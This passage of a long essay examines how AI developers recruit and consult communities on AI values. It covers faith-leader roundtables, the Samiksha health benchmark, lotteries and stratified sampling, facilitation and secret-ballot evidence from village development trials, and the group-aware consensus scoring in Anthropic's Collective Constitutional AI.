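Anthropic has also appealed for advisers at a political conference. DeSmog's *Anthropic Crowdsourced Ethics Feedback at a Far-Right London Confab* (2026) describes a speech in June by Chloe Lubinski, who leads the company's work with faith and philosophy traditions. She told the Alliance for Responsible Citizenship that AI labs need "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend". Other speakers included the British politicians Nigel Farage and Kemi Badenoch. DeSmog, an outlet that mainly covers opposition to climate policy, reports that oil and gas investors help fund the alliance.

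A speech to conservatives fits Anthropic's stated aim of meeting people with a range of political beliefs, and it would be unfair to judge its outreach by one audience. But a company that recruits at a conference is choosing from people the organisers selected and who could afford a ticket. An outsider would need a full list of the groups Anthropic has approached to check whether other audiences balanced this one.

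### The Faith-AI Covenant

The New York roundtable in spring 2026 relied more on institutions. The Geneva-based Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities organised it as the first meeting of a project called the Faith-AI Covenant. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic and OpenAI sit down with religious leaders to seek ethical advice*, the alliance began in 2018 as a way to involve religious leaders in issues such as extremism, human trafficking and child protection. Besides the Sikh Coalition and the Greek Orthodox Archdiocese, the groups present included the Hindu Temple Society of North America, the Baha'i International Community and the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints.

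An alliance with years of contacts can gather representatives of many faiths much faster than an AI company could. But the alliance influences which groups attend, and each group can influence whom it sends, so a Sikh shopkeeper in Queens may have two gatekeepers between her and OpenAI. The groups also differ in how much authority they have. An archdiocese has authority over its parishes, whereas an advocacy group like the Sikh Coalition has none over the temples whose members it defends.

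Dana Humaid, who heads the alliance, has described the roundtable as a space for dialogue between people who build AI and faith leaders with moral, civic and community responsibilities. International Business Times UK's *New York Hosts Inaugural Faith-AI Covenant Roundtable* reports that the organisers plan to visit six more cities. The problem of selection will vary by city. China's government decides which religious bodies may operate legally, so the roundtable planned for Beijing may include only approved ones.

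Joanna Shields, a partner in the project, told the Associated Press (via CP24) that she hopes the meetings will eventually produce "a set of norms or principles" for companies to follow. Rabbi Diana Gerson of the New York Board of Rabbis warned that religious communities have different priorities. The organisers would do well to publish their criteria for invitations before any company agrees to follow such principles.

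### Organisations that know a community

Organisations can help a developer learn which problems recur in a community. Hamna, Bhat and colleagues used them this way to create Samiksha, a test of how well chatbots answer health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam (*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, 2026).

The researchers emailed Indian health organisations that worked closely with local communities. Five agreed to take part, and each chose its own representative. In short interviews, the representatives described what people ask and what makes an answer useful. The researchers condensed their notes into eight main topics, such as reproductive health and care for older relatives, with a ninth category for anything else.

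Karya, an organisation that offers paid digital work to people with few opportunities, then recruited 15 data workers, five for each language. Each wrote about 50 questions, spread evenly across the topics, and earned 10 rupees per question. Together they produced 810 questions. One was written from the point of view of a mother whose family and friends were telling her to have another child, and who wanted to know whether she could avoid a second caesarean. Another was about what to do when older women at home recommended breastfeeding straight after birth but hospital doctors prevented it.

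Samiksha's two-stage design limits what any one gatekeeper can do. The organisations influenced the topics but did not choose the workers or write their questions. They could still have left out an important topic, which would then get questions only if a worker thought to put it in the last category. Because the questions were divided evenly, a community's biggest worry got no more of them than its smallest. An organiser could check for gaps by asking a separate group of patients to list topics before showing them the organisations' list.

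The participants were also unusual in some ways. All 15 workers were between 19 and 36 and used chatbots regularly, and all but one had a university education. Questions about the care of older people therefore came from younger adults, who might ask how to stop a father eating salty snacks. The father might have asked a different question, such as how to stop his children interfering. Four of the five organisations had already launched a chatbot, so they were unlikely to argue that people should not get health advice from one.

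The organisations were not paid for the staff time they gave. They were willing to help but had little time to spare, so Hamna and colleagues kept the interviews short. Even so, an unpaid request favours organisations whose staff can leave their usual work. A volunteer group that runs a Saturday clinic may know just as much but not have time to reply.

### When organisations replace the people they serve

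In Samiksha, organisations were one source of participants among several. In Allegheny County, where officials described meetings with service providers as community input on a child-welfare tool, organisations and professionals seem to have been almost the only source. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* lists the outside "stakeholders" named in an evaluation of the process: child-welfare staff and managers, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. Families whose records the tool would score do not appear as participants in any of the county documents it examined.

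Some of these professionals had knowledge that the county needed, so it would have been foolish to design the system without asking them. A separate analysis, which the study cites, found that the tool's scores alone would have produced a 20 percent disparity between Black and white children in decisions about which reports to investigate. Workers reduced it to 9 percent by considering each family's circumstances and allowing for the tool's limitations.

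But when other researchers worked with affected families, they recorded objections to treating poverty as a sign that a child is in danger. This objection does not appear in the county's documents, even as one that officials rejected. A family could have raised it at a meeting without anyone writing it down, so its absence does not prove that every intermediary ignored it. Still, this is some of the better evidence that consulting professionals instead of affected people can change what an organiser hears.

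A service provider that depends on county contracts also has a reason to avoid awkward questions about the county's plans. Organisers can reduce this problem by asking an organisation to pass on an invitation to everyone it serves rather than pick someone suitable. They should also let people apply directly, since the organisation may have lost touch with those who were unhappy with it.

### Panels and focus groups

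An organiser can also recruit particular kinds of people as individuals. Hamna and colleagues describe STELA, a 2024 project that held focus groups with underrepresented communities in the United States to develop rules for chatbot behaviour. Recruiting a group from one community avoids the problem Mansbridge saw in relying on a single member.

The main weakness of this approach is that somebody has to decide which communities count as underrepresented. A project might hold one group for Latino participants and none for people with disabilities, and a disabled Latina would then take part only as a Latina. Focus groups are also small, so if six of eight people want a chatbot to avoid giving religious advice, the organiser learns that the opinion exists and why people hold it, but very little about how common it is.

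A local recruiter can also influence who joins a focus group. Recruiters who need eight people at short notice will probably start with those who came last time, or ask a community centre to send some regulars. The centre's manager can then choose who is invited, much as a headman can decide which hamlets hear about a meeting.

Commercial panels avoid local leaders by recruiting online. They are quick and can supply thousands of people, but they miss anyone who does not sign up for paid surveys. Developers may add their own screening rules, as Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project and an OpenAI survey did. Where panel members live also matters. Hamna and colleagues cite research finding that people outside a region were more likely than residents to accept exaggerated or stereotyped pictures of it as representative. A company that wants to know about life in Kerala should therefore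 not fill its panel with people whose parents left decades ago.

Samiksha gives little support for saving money by having an AI model judge answers as the community would. When data workers and two AI models rated the same chatbot answers, the models' scores correlated with each other at about 0.40 but with the human scores at only about 0.13, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Disagreement among the human raters may explain some of this gap, but a consultation is partly meant to find such disagreement, and the models' scores hardly varied.

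### Drawing names by lot

A lottery takes the choice of individuals away from everyone, including the developer. It works badly for small groups, though. Suppose 5 percent of a town's residents belong to a minority faith, and an organiser picks 15 residents completely at random. Each pick has a 95 percent chance of being someone from outside the minority, so the chance that all 15 are is:

0.95^15 ≈ 0.46, or 46 percent

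For a group of 100, the chance is much lower:

0.95^100 ≈ 0.006, or 0.6 percent

One member of the minority may not be enough either, since that person might keep quiet or have unusual opinions. A random group of 15 will include at most one minority member about 83 percent of the time, compared with about 4 percent for a group of 100.

Stratified random selection solves much of this problem. The organiser divides the population into subgroups, gives each its share of places and chooses people by lot within each subgroup. A minority that makes up 5% of the population gets exactly five places in a group of 100, but in a group of 15 its share is three-quarters of a place, which the organiser has to round up to one or down to none. A company that can afford to seat only 15 people therefore can't rely on even a well-run lottery to make them representative.

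The organiser of a lottery also has to allow for people who say no. Suppose the organiser invites 10,000 residents at random, including 500 from the minority. Of the other 9,500, 5 percent accept, so 475 volunteer. Only 1 percent of the minority accept, perhaps because they distrust the company, so five volunteer. If the organiser then drew 100 names from the 480 volunteers, the minority would get about one place on average, instead of the five that would match its share of the people invited.

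With five reserved places, all five minority volunteers get in, while each of the others has a 20 percent chance. This is fair to the people who received invitations, even though it looks unfair to the other volunteers. Someone in the minority had a 1 percent chance of accepting and was then sure of a place, while someone in the majority had a 5 percent chance of accepting and then a 20 percent chance of a place, which also comes to 1 percent.

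The five people who accepted may still differ from the 495 who did not. Suppose half the minority work long hours and accept 0.4 percent of invitations, while the other half accept 1.6 percent. On average, four of the five volunteers will come from the half with more free time. The organiser cannot correct this in the draw, because there are only five volunteers for five places.

Sending the minority five times as many invitations would produce about 25 volunteers, roughly 20 with free time and five without. The organiser could then reserve two or three places for those with free time and the same number for those without. Paying people and providing childcare might help more, by making it easier for people who work long hours to accept.

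These corrections work only for differences that the organiser can measure. An organiser can usually find out people's age, sex and district, but probably not whether they fear their priest or dislike AI companies. If people who dislike AI companies throw the letter away, the group can match the population on every recorded characteristic and still be friendlier to the developer than the population is.

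Lotteries also become very expensive when the community is small. Suppose a developer wants 100 members of a faith that makes up 1 percent of a country, and 5 percent of those who get a letter accept. The developer would need to send about 200,000 letters using a general list of addresses, but only about 2,000 using a list of the faith's members. The faith's national council may have such a list, but using it would give the council a chance to influence the lottery.

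The council could remove its critics from the list, or leave out people who attend services twice a year and never registered. It could also write to members beforehand to say that loyal believers will decline, or that all members should support the official position. A developer can compare the list with a census or survey, if one records religion, to see whether women, young people or certain districts are missing. The developer should also contact the selected people itself and not tell the council who they are.

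### Using more than one route

Even a well-run lottery will miss some of the people a consultation most needs. In the Catholic diocese described earlier, parish registers might help an organiser draw a random sample of members, but they would be a poor way to find people who left the Church over its teaching on divorce. A divorce counsellor, a support group and a local newspaper advertisement might each reach a few of them. Using all three would be better than relying on the counsellor, who might suggest only clients who are doing well.

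The organiser can then add these people to the group chosen by lot, but should count their answers separately. Suppose 50 of 100 Catholics chosen by lot want a chatbot to mention Church teaching only when someone asks about it, and so do all 20 people recruited through other routes. Combining the groups would raise support from 50 to 58 percent, even though nobody had changed their mind. The 20 can explain what it is like to hear about Church teaching at the wrong moment, but the 100 better show how many members agree.

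## Running the discussion and the vote

A representative group can still reach a conclusion that most of its members do not hold. The outcome may depend on who leads the discussion, who speaks and how the group decides. Researchers have tested several of these choices in villages and savings groups, but none of their studies involved AI, so we can only infer how the results apply to a session on AI values.

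Suppose the developer has gathered 100 Catholics, chosen by lot from the diocese, to discuss when a chatbot should mention Church teaching on divorce.

### Who leads the discussion

A facilitator decides who speaks next, which points to pursue and when a group has agreed. A facilitator's influence is usually hard to measure, because an organiser may give the most difficult group to the most experienced facilitator. A national forum in São Tomé and Príncipe, an island country off West Africa, avoided this problem by assigning discussion leaders to meetings at random. Using data from the forum, Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu (2006) found in *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations* that the leaders' own preferences significantly influenced what the meetings concluded.

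Beath, Christia and Enikolopov (2013), in *Direct Democracy and Resource Allocation*, found a similar pattern in Afghanistan, where elected village councils ran public meetings to choose aid projects. According to monitoring data, council members had more influence than other attendees in 98 percent of the meetings and determined the final choice entirely in 35 percent. These councils had more power than an ordinary facilitator because they also made the decision after the meeting.

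Facilitators do not always have this effect. After large gas reserves were discovered in Tanzania, Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues invited a nationally representative sample of voters to discuss what the country should do with the money. Participants heard from well-known experts and talked in small groups. The discussions increased support for limits on government borrowing and for independent oversight of gas revenues, and the researchers found no evidence that facilitators or other group members caused the changes. The experts may have reduced facilitators' influence by supplying information and arguments that participants would otherwise have had to get from whoever led their group, but the Tanzanian and São Tomé events differed in too many ways to be sure.

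For the Catholic panel, the cautious inference is that neither a priest nor one of the developer's employees should lead a table, since both may want a particular answer. The developer could also assign facilitators to tables by lot and check whether they affected the results. Suppose two facilitators each lead four of eight tables, and support for mentioning Church teaching is higher at all four of one facilitator's tables than at any of the other's. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because only two of the 70 ways to divide the tables equally between them would produce that split, a probability of about 3 percent.

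### Who speaks and who gets an answer

India's constitution requires villages to hold public assemblies, called gram sabhas. *Deliberative Democracy in an Unequal World* (Parthasarathy, Palaniswamy and Rao, 2019) used software to analyse transcripts of these assemblies in South India, looking at whether people could speak and whether anyone listened to them. Women were less likely than men to speak or set the agenda. When women raised a matter, they were less likely to get a relevant response from state officials.

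Parthasarathy and colleagues conclude that the assemblies were still more than "talking shops", because they gave citizens opportunities to challenge their elected officials. A meeting can therefore hold leaders to account even when some participants have much less influence than others.

A meeting can be well attended even when few people take part. The average Afghan meeting drew 143 villagers and 12 council members, about a third of the adult population. Roughly half the council members gave an opinion, compared with one in eight of the other men and one in twenty of the women. Even if all 143 villagers had been men, only about 18 would have spoken.

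Unequal speaking time does not always change what a group thinks, because quiet people can ignore a talkative neighbour. In *Deliberative Distortions*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues describe three ways critics say discussion distorts opinion. Homogenisation reduces the spread of opinions, polarisation moves the average opinion towards the nearer extreme, and domination moves it towards the opinions of advantaged members.

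An organiser can look for domination by asking everyone to answer privately before and after the discussion. Suppose four parish officials average 8 out of 10 in their support for mentioning Church teaching, and the six other Catholics at their table average 3, giving a table average of 5. If that rises to 6.5 after an hour, the group has moved towards the officials. The others may have deferred to them, or the officials may have had better arguments. The averages don't show which, but the organiser could ask the people who changed their minds to explain why in private.

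The Indian transcripts also suggest that the developer's staff should record more than speaking time, including whose questions they answered and whose topics the tables took up. If a theologian's remark leads to twenty minutes of discussion and a cleaner's gets only a thank-you, the two have not had equal influence, even if they had equal turns to speak. Starting with a short turn for everyone could still help, because people would hear several opinions before the most confident speaker framed the question.

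### Seats reserved for women

Organisers often try to correct unequal participation by reserving places for people who would otherwise have few. *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (Olken, 2010) cites a randomised policy experiment in India, studied by Raghabendra Chattopadhyay and Esther Duflo, as evidence that reserving positions for women can bring the chosen projects closer to what women want.

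Reserved seats seem to do less for women who do not hold them. In the South Indian assemblies, quotas for women on village councils had little effect on whether women in the audience spoke, but they made officials more likely to hear the women who did. In Afghanistan, the aid programme required every council to have equal numbers of men and women, but only one in twenty of the ordinary women at meetings gave an opinion. Custom in rural Afghanistan usually excludes women from village decisions, and seats on a new council did not change what other women felt able to say in public.

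It also matters which women have influence. Beath and colleagues interviewed women whom both men and women considered influential, and most were related to powerful men. These women's preferences affected the choice of project in villages that held meetings. But their influence did not make ordinary women more satisfied, which suggests the two groups wanted different things. The researchers could not check this directly because they had not asked ordinary women beforehand what they wanted.

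These results are consistent if a reserved seat mainly gives power to the person who fills it. Decisions may then move towards what women want when that person wants the same things and has a real say, even if women in the audience stay quiet. They may change little if the seat goes to the headman's wife and she agrees with him.

Organisers can also reserve a whole decision for women. In the Indonesian aid programme that Olken studied, each village proposed one general project and another that only women could choose. Drinking water made up 27 percent of the women's projects and 8 percent of the general ones. This matched earlier interviews, in which 23 percent of women but only 3 percent of men ranked drinking water first. But villagers often called the general project the "men's project", and men may have felt freer to ignore women's wishes when choosing it because women had a project of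 their own.

This evidence suggests that the organiser of an AI consultation should decide what a reserved seat is for. Three women on a panel of twelve can tell the other nine something they did not know, but they will lose any vote that divides the panel by sex. If the question is how a chatbot should answer a Catholic woman who wants to leave a violent husband, the organiser could have the women on the panel discuss and vote separately, then publish their result beside the full panel's. The parish council should not choose who fills the reserved seats, since it could pick women who agree with its leaders. These suggestions are inferences from village politics, where the decisions were about wells and roads.

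### Meetings and ballots in Indonesia

Olken's main experiment compared two ways of choosing projects. In 2005 and 2006, 49 villages in East Java, North Sumatra and Southeast Sulawesi were preparing proposals for the aid programme. A lottery assigned 17 of them to hold direct votes, while the other 32 decided at meetings.

About 48 people attended a typical meeting, out of an average village population of 2,200. Most of them were officials, neighbourhood heads or representatives of village groups. In the villages with direct votes, nearly every hamlet had a polling station, and the ballot had a picture of each project. About 80 percent of villagers took part. Voting took about ten minutes, compared with three hours for a meeting.

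This large increase in participation had no effect on the type of general project that villages chose. Roads and bridges made up 59 percent of the projects in voting villages and 61 percent in meeting villages. The planned locations changed somewhat, but did not clearly shift towards poorer hamlets.

The women's projects changed more. Voting moved them to poorer hamlets, as one would expect if poor women had gained influence. But it also brought the type of project slightly closer to what village leaders wanted, with more roads and bridges and less irrigation. With so few villages, the change in type could be due to chance.

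Olken's explanation is that women chose projects by location more than by type. Almost everyone he interviewed would rather have a second-best project in their own hamlet than their favourite project somewhere too far away to use. Leaders may have had more influence over what the poorest hamlets proposed, so a poor woman who voted for her own hamlet might have had to vote for a road. The poorest hamlets were 19 percentage points more likely than the richest to propose a road as the women's project, although the difference was not statistically significant either.

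Men may have kept the general project unchanged by making deals. One village head needed Hamlet Five's support in the next election and had planned to use his influence at a meeting to send the project there. When he learned that villagers would vote directly, he persuaded Hamlet Four to support Hamlet Five's project by promising to lobby for a road in Hamlet Four later. Village leaders meet every year and can return such favours. Women rarely made village decisions together, so they had less reason to trust a promise about next year.

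Repeated AI consultations with the same organisations could create similar opportunities. A council might support another faith's wording on blasphemy this year in return for help with its own wording on divorce next year. This is speculative, but it is a reason to bring in new participants for each round, which a fresh lottery would do automatically.

### Secret ballots in Afghanistan

Secret ballots had a clearer effect on decisions in Afghanistan. Beath and colleagues ran their trial in 250 villages that were receiving grants averaging about $31,000 from the National Solidarity Program, the country's largest development programme. Half the villages chose projects by secret ballot. The other half held open meetings, and their village councils then made the final choice.

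The researchers recorded what people wanted before the villages learned which procedure they would use. In each village, they interviewed ten randomly selected male heads of household, a group of male leaders and a group of influential women. Each had to choose from 15 types of project.

When the council decided after a meeting, a village was more likely to select projects that male leaders had wanted, but the leaders' preferences made no detectable difference when residents voted in secret. Ordinary men's preferences mattered under both procedures. A simpler analysis showed the same difference between procedures for each village's top-ranked project, but no clear difference for all selected projects.

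Projects chosen by ballot were also further from the headman's house than those chosen at meetings. This difference appeared only when the current headman was already in office when the decision was made, and it did not appear for projects funded by other programmes. Both checks make it more likely that the meetings had let headmen pull projects towards their own homes.

Beath and colleagues think it unlikely that leaders' influence helped villages by bringing in better knowledge of which projects would work, partly because villagers were less satisfied when the selected projects were ones that leaders had wanted. But projects were not randomly assigned to villages, so something else could explain the lower satisfaction. Although the ballots reduced leaders' control, Beath and colleagues (2017) found no systematic evidence in the published version of the study that projects chosen by ballot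 had a greater impact on average.

Beath and colleagues suggest several reasons why ballots changed decisions more in Afghanistan than in Indonesia. Their trial had five times as many villages, so it could detect smaller effects. Afghan villagers had no guarantee of another grant, which made it harder to trade support now for a favour later. Indonesia had also recently made its village leaders more accountable, so they may have had less power to impose their wishes at meetings.

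Turnout does not explain the difference, because voting increased participation about twentyfold in Indonesia but less than twofold in Afghanistan, where an average of 251 people voted, compared with those who attended meetings. The Afghan ballots also kept people's choices private and took the final decision away from the council.

The second change is especially relevant to AI companies. In every referendum village that monitors visited, the projects with the most votes were selected. An AI developer that holds a secret ballot but then decides for itself isn't following the same procedure. It would also have to commit to the result in advance, at least for a few questions where it could accept any of the options. This too is an inference, and no trial in such a setting has separated the effect of a binding result from the effect of secrecy.

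### Who writes the ballot

Voters can choose only from the options on the ballot, and neither trial gave all residents control over those options. In Indonesia, small meetings in each hamlet nominated the projects. In Afghanistan, the village council drew up the list of projects after consulting residents.

People adjusted these lists when they knew how the village would decide. In North Sumatra, hamlets made their nominations after hearing whether there would be a vote. Villages that expected one proposed more roads, the most popular type of project, and fewer water and sanitation projects. Afghan councils seem to have proposed fewer of the leaders' favourite projects when they expected a secret ballot, but the difference was not statistically significant. Beath and colleagues think that councils feared political damage from offering voters a list that obviously ignored their wishes. If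 so, expecting a secret vote can make the people who write the options take more account of what voters want.

A rule made outside the community can also remove an option. Many Afghans wanted schools or clinics, but villages rarely proposed them because such projects required coordination with government ministries. In interviews after the decision, 40 percent of respondents said their village had not considered some important projects. The figure was the same whether the village chose projects by vote or at a meeting, so holding a fair vote did not make the list more complete.

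A developer that writes the statements people vote on has much the same power as an Afghan council. Judging by the Afghan complaints, it should let participants add options before the vote.

How similar options appear on a ballot also affects who wins. In the Indonesian votes, the project with the most votes won, even without a majority. About 40 percent of the projects on the final lists differed from another project only in location. This may help explain why voting on the general project tended to favour smaller hamlets over larger ones. Olken suggests that large hamlets were tempted to compete alone, while small ones realised they needed allies.

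The same rule could distort a vote on chatbot behaviour. Suppose the 100 Catholics have three options:

- Mention Church teaching whenever divorce comes up: 40 votes
- Mention it only if the user asks: 35 votes
- Mention it only if the user asks and says they are Catholic: 25 votes

The first option wins, although 60 people want the chatbot to wait until someone asks. If staff merged the other two options, the merged option would probably win. Indonesian project staff had to make similar judgements when they combined overlapping ideas before printing the ballots. An AI developer could reduce its influence over the result by asking people to rate or rank every option.

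### Voting in secret after an open discussion

The Indonesian and Afghan ballots differed from meetings in several ways at once. A trial in Uganda comes closer to testing secrecy by itself. *Leader Selection and Service Delivery in Community Groups* (Deserranno, Stryjan and Sulaiman, 2019) reports the trial, which involved 92 new savings groups in Karamoja, the country's poorest region. The non-profit BRAC had set up the groups, each with up to 30 young women who saved a little every week and could borrow from the shared fund. Each group had to choose five leaders, who would decide which members got loans.

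All 92 groups talked openly about who should lead them, at a meeting every member attended. In half the groups, members kept talking until they agreed on a name. In the other half, members then wrote their choice on paper and put it in a basket. They could vote for anyone in the group, including someone nobody had nominated aloud, and an outside staff member counted the votes. Deserranno and colleagues kept the other details of the meetings the same.

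Groups that decided in the open chose leaders who owned more than ordinary members and were 44 percent more likely to have employment connections, according to Stryjan in *Inside the black box of participatory democracy*. In groups with a secret vote, leaders and other members did not differ significantly in economic terms. One plausible explanation is that people who may need a loan hesitate to oppose a wealthy neighbour aloud, though the trial did not test this directly.

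How the groups chose their leaders seems to have affected who benefited. Many women left both kinds of group in the first year, but the dropout rate was 32 percent higher in groups that had chosen leaders by open discussion. In those groups, members who had started with no savings were especially likely to leave. Three years after the groups began, those that had chosen leaders by secret vote were giving poor members more credit and keeping them longer, and were no less economically efficient.

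A student thesis, Borne (2023), offers weaker support. It compared secret ballots with a show of hands for choosing public investments in Cabo Delgado, a province in northern Mozambique. The secret ballots produced choices closer to the interests of the general population and increased trust in local leaders.

The Uganda trial was about choosing people, and secrecy might not have the same effect on a choice between principles. The members were also all young women from small areas. Stryjan expects the gap between the two methods to be larger in more diverse groups, where differences in status are greater, but the trial could not test that.

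Still, the basic procedure would be easy to use in an AI consultation. The Catholics could discuss a question openly, hear the best arguments from each side and then vote in private. They should also be able to write in an answer that nobody defended aloud, as the Ugandan women could. A divorced man might say nothing while his parish priest argues for mentioning Church teaching, and then vote against it. Applying the procedure to AI consultations is an inference, but it requires fewer assumptions than the others because all the groups in the trial had an open discussion.

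A secret ballot is less secret in a small group. If all eight people at a table vote the same way and the organiser announces the result, everyone knows how everyone else voted. If the result is seven to one, the other seven may be able to guess who disagreed. The organiser can avoid this by combining the ballots from all the tables before announcing any results. Privacy also depends on how the vote is run. A programme in Afghanistan designed its ballots to be secret, but monitors judged that voters had enough privacy in only 83 percent of villages.

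### Why people liked voting

In both Indonesia and Afghanistan, villagers were happier after a vote than after a meeting. The Indonesian increase is striking because voting had not changed the type of general project chosen. Across both kinds of project, respondents in voting villages were 21 percentage points more likely to say that the choice matched their wishes, 18 points more likely to expect some personal benefit, and 13 points more likely to be satisfied with the aid programme.

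One explanation is that people value having a say, even when it doesn't change the outcome. Olken found that the increase in satisfaction remained after controlling for the type of project, its location and whether it was the respondent's favourite. Results for the women's project also support this explanation, because satisfaction with it rose only among women, the only people allowed to vote on it.

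Leaders may instead have won support with promises, as the head who wanted a project for Hamlet Five did. People in voting villages were 34 points more likely to report that someone had lobbied them. But only two respondents said anyone had offered them something for their support. Participation itself seems the better explanation, though a survey could easily miss a vague promise of a future road.

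The increase in satisfaction may not last or apply everywhere. Olken interviewed five households in each village soon after the decision, before the projects were built. The benefits were concentrated in poorer villages. In a village near the bottom of the sample's range of household spending, voting raised the perceived fairness of the decision by about 12 points on a 100-point scale, but it had almost no effect in a village near the top.

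The Afghan survey took place later, about a year after work on the projects began. Beath and colleagues combined the answers to four questions, including whether people approved of their leaders' work and whether their household was better off than the year before. Both men and women gave more positive answers in villages that had voted. As in Indonesia, most of the difference remained after the researchers accounted for which project the village had chosen.

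An AI developer should therefore be careful about citing participants' satisfaction as evidence that it followed their wishes. If the Indonesian result also holds for AI consultations, people may be satisfied with a vote even when the company adopts the rule it would have written anyway.

Voting also left people better informed, which may be more useful than making them satisfied. People in the Indonesian villages that voted were 18 points more likely to know which general project had won and where it would be, and 25 points more likely to know this about the women's project. A community that knows what its representatives decided can object more easily. But most adults in the Indonesian villages voted, whereas the Catholic panel has 100 of the diocese's 40,000 members. The Indonesian men who could not vote on the women's project were no more satisfied with it than before, so it is reasonable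 to infer that a panel's vote will do little to make a rule acceptable to the rest of the diocese, and that the developer will have to tell them about it and ask them separately.

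## Turning people's answers into rules for a model

After a vote, the developer must turn ballots and comments into sentences it can use to train a model. Its staff decide which statements to delete, which to merge, how much agreement a statement needs and how to word the result. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published detailed accounts of how they made these decisions.

### How Collective Constitutional AI collected rules

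In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked a sample of Americans to help write rules for a chatbot. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) write that the result was, to their knowledge, the first language model trained on principles the public had supplied collectively.

A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. It could not match them by race because its tools did not track race. Participants also had to have discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. The team added this filter because people in its pilots had submitted confused or irrelevant statements, even after the team tried to explain the subject.

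The filter excluded the 42 percent of Americans who had not heard of ChatGPT by March 2023, along with anyone who had heard of it but never talked about it. Huang and colleagues assumed that this would not bias the sample much, since 58 percent had heard of it. But the sample could match the country on age and income and still consist of people with an unusual interest in AI, leaving no say in a chatbot's rules to people who first use one when their bank installs it.

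Participants used Polis, an open-source website that shows people short statements and lets them agree, disagree or pass. Once they had voted on 30, they could add their own. The team wrote 21 "seed" statements to show what a suitable rule looked like, and based seven of them on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 votes per person. The paper reports 34 per person, but that seems to be the number of votes per submitted statement.

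The Collective Intelligence Project then moderated the 1,127 statements, cutting them to 275. It did this alone, according to Anthropic's blog post *Collective Constitutional AI*, but followed criteria it had set with Anthropic beforehand. It deleted statements that were duplicate, nonsensical, hateful, irrelevant or technically infeasible, and rewrote some badly phrased ones instead of deleting them.

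Some deletions were more debatable. One participant wanted to keep people with criminal records from using AI, and another wanted the AI to report illegal activity. The moderators removed both statements, the second because changing a constitution could not give the model a way to report anyone. Removing statements that training cannot implement makes sense if the only aim is to train a model, but it also removes demands on the company. The moderators would probably also have removed a statement that Anthropic should not sell chatbots to schools. An organiser could put such statements to a separate vote, so the company at least learns how many people agree.

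### How the score for agreement works

Polis puts participants who vote alike into the same opinion group, even if they differ in religion, race or region. It found two groups, with 708 and 386 members. The total of 1,094 exceeds the 1,002 people in the final sample, probably because the published group sizes include participants whose data the team later removed as invalid.

The team ranked the statements by group-aware consensus, a score that multiplies the rates of agreement with a statement across opinion groups. In symbols, for a statement *s* and groups *g*:

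GAC(s) = ∏ P(agree | g, s)

P(agree | g, s) is the estimated chance that a random member of group *g* agrees with the statement, and ∏ means multiplying these chances for all the groups. The score is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if any group has no members who agree. Multiplying makes it hard for a large group to outvote a small one, because strong support in the large group cannot make up for weak support in the small one. The scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70.

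Only statements that scored at least 0.723 became rules. Huang and colleagues set this cut-off to produce a document about as long as Anthropic's own constitution, because they knew their training method worked with that length, not because 0.723 seemed a fair level of agreement. They counted 95 separate ideas in Anthropic's constitution, then took the highest-scoring public statements until these also contained 95 ideas. If Anthropic's staff had written a longer constitution, more of the public's statements would have become rules.

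The examples below use the two reported groups. They assume that everyone votes on every statement and that nobody changes group.

| Agree in group of 708 | Agree in group of 386 | Overall support | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 75% | 88% | 0.7125 | Fails |
| 95% | 309 people (80.1%) | 90% | 0.760 | Passes |
| 95% | 293 people (75.9%) | 88% | 0.721 | Fails |
| 658 people (92.9%) | 309 people (80.1%) | 88% | 0.744 | Passes |

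In the first row, 0.95 × 0.75 = 0.7125, so the statement fails even though 88 percent of all participants support it. The "weighted average" of moral views that Sam Altman has suggested could produce a different result, because in an average the larger group's enthusiasm can offset the smaller group's doubts.

The second and third rows differ by only 16 people. The statement passes with 309 supporters in the smaller group, but fails if 16 of them, or 1.5 percent of all participants, stop agreeing. About 34 people in the larger group would have to switch to have the same effect. The formula therefore protects a minority, but it also means that a leader with a following in the smaller group could remove a popular rule by persuading 16 people to vote against it. This was unlikely in 2023, when a survey company had recruited the participants from across the country. It would be much easier in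 a consultation of one congregation, where members know each other and the leader can find out when the vote is.

In the last row, 50 members of the larger group belong to a minority faith, and all 50 oppose the statement. Everyone else in their group agrees, and so do 309 people in the smaller group. The statement passes with about 88 percent support overall, even though it failed in the first row, also with about 88 percent support overall. The formula protects people only if their votes form a cluster large enough for the software to treat as a group, and the votes of these 50 do not.

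An organiser could count the 50 as a third group, but their agreement rate is zero, so the score would be zero. Any small community counted as a group could veto any rule by voting together. Adding groups also lowers the scores of statements that nobody strongly opposes. With three groups that each agree at a rate of 90 percent, the score is 0.729, which passes. With four, it is 0.656, which fails. Whoever decided which communities counted as groups would have much control over the rules, and community leaders would have good reason to lobby for a place.

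It would be safer to leave the formula alone and publish each community's votes beside the overall score. The company could then promise to explain in writing why it adopted any rule that most of a community opposed. Huang and colleagues chose not to break down the votes by demographic group, partly to protect participants' privacy and partly to avoid claiming that a few people spoke for everyone like them. Those are good reasons, but as a result readers cannot tell from the published analysis whether a minority faith rejected one of the rules.

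The real statements also got far fewer votes than the ones in these examples. If 38,252 votes were spread evenly over 275 statements, each statement would get about 139, with roughly 50 from the smaller group. Two or three people could then decide whether a borderline statement passed. A community of 50 would cast about six votes on each statement, too few to learn much about what the community thinks.

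### From statements to a trained model

Three people then merged similar statements. For example, they reduced ten statements about bias and objectivity to four. Merging prevents someone from giving an idea more weight by getting twenty friends to submit it. But it also hides how many people independently had the same idea, and Anthropic acknowledges that keeping the duplicates might have better preserved majority opinion. Anthropic's own constitution had no rule against repetition and used the word "harmless" six times.

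The team then reworded the statements, because the training method required instructions of the form "Choose the response that is more X". One seed statement said that the AI should never provide information unless it was very confident that the information was valid. This became an instruction to choose the response "least likely" to provide information without that confidence. The rewording turned a ban into a comparison, so the model learns to prefer one of two replies even if both contain a doubtful claim.

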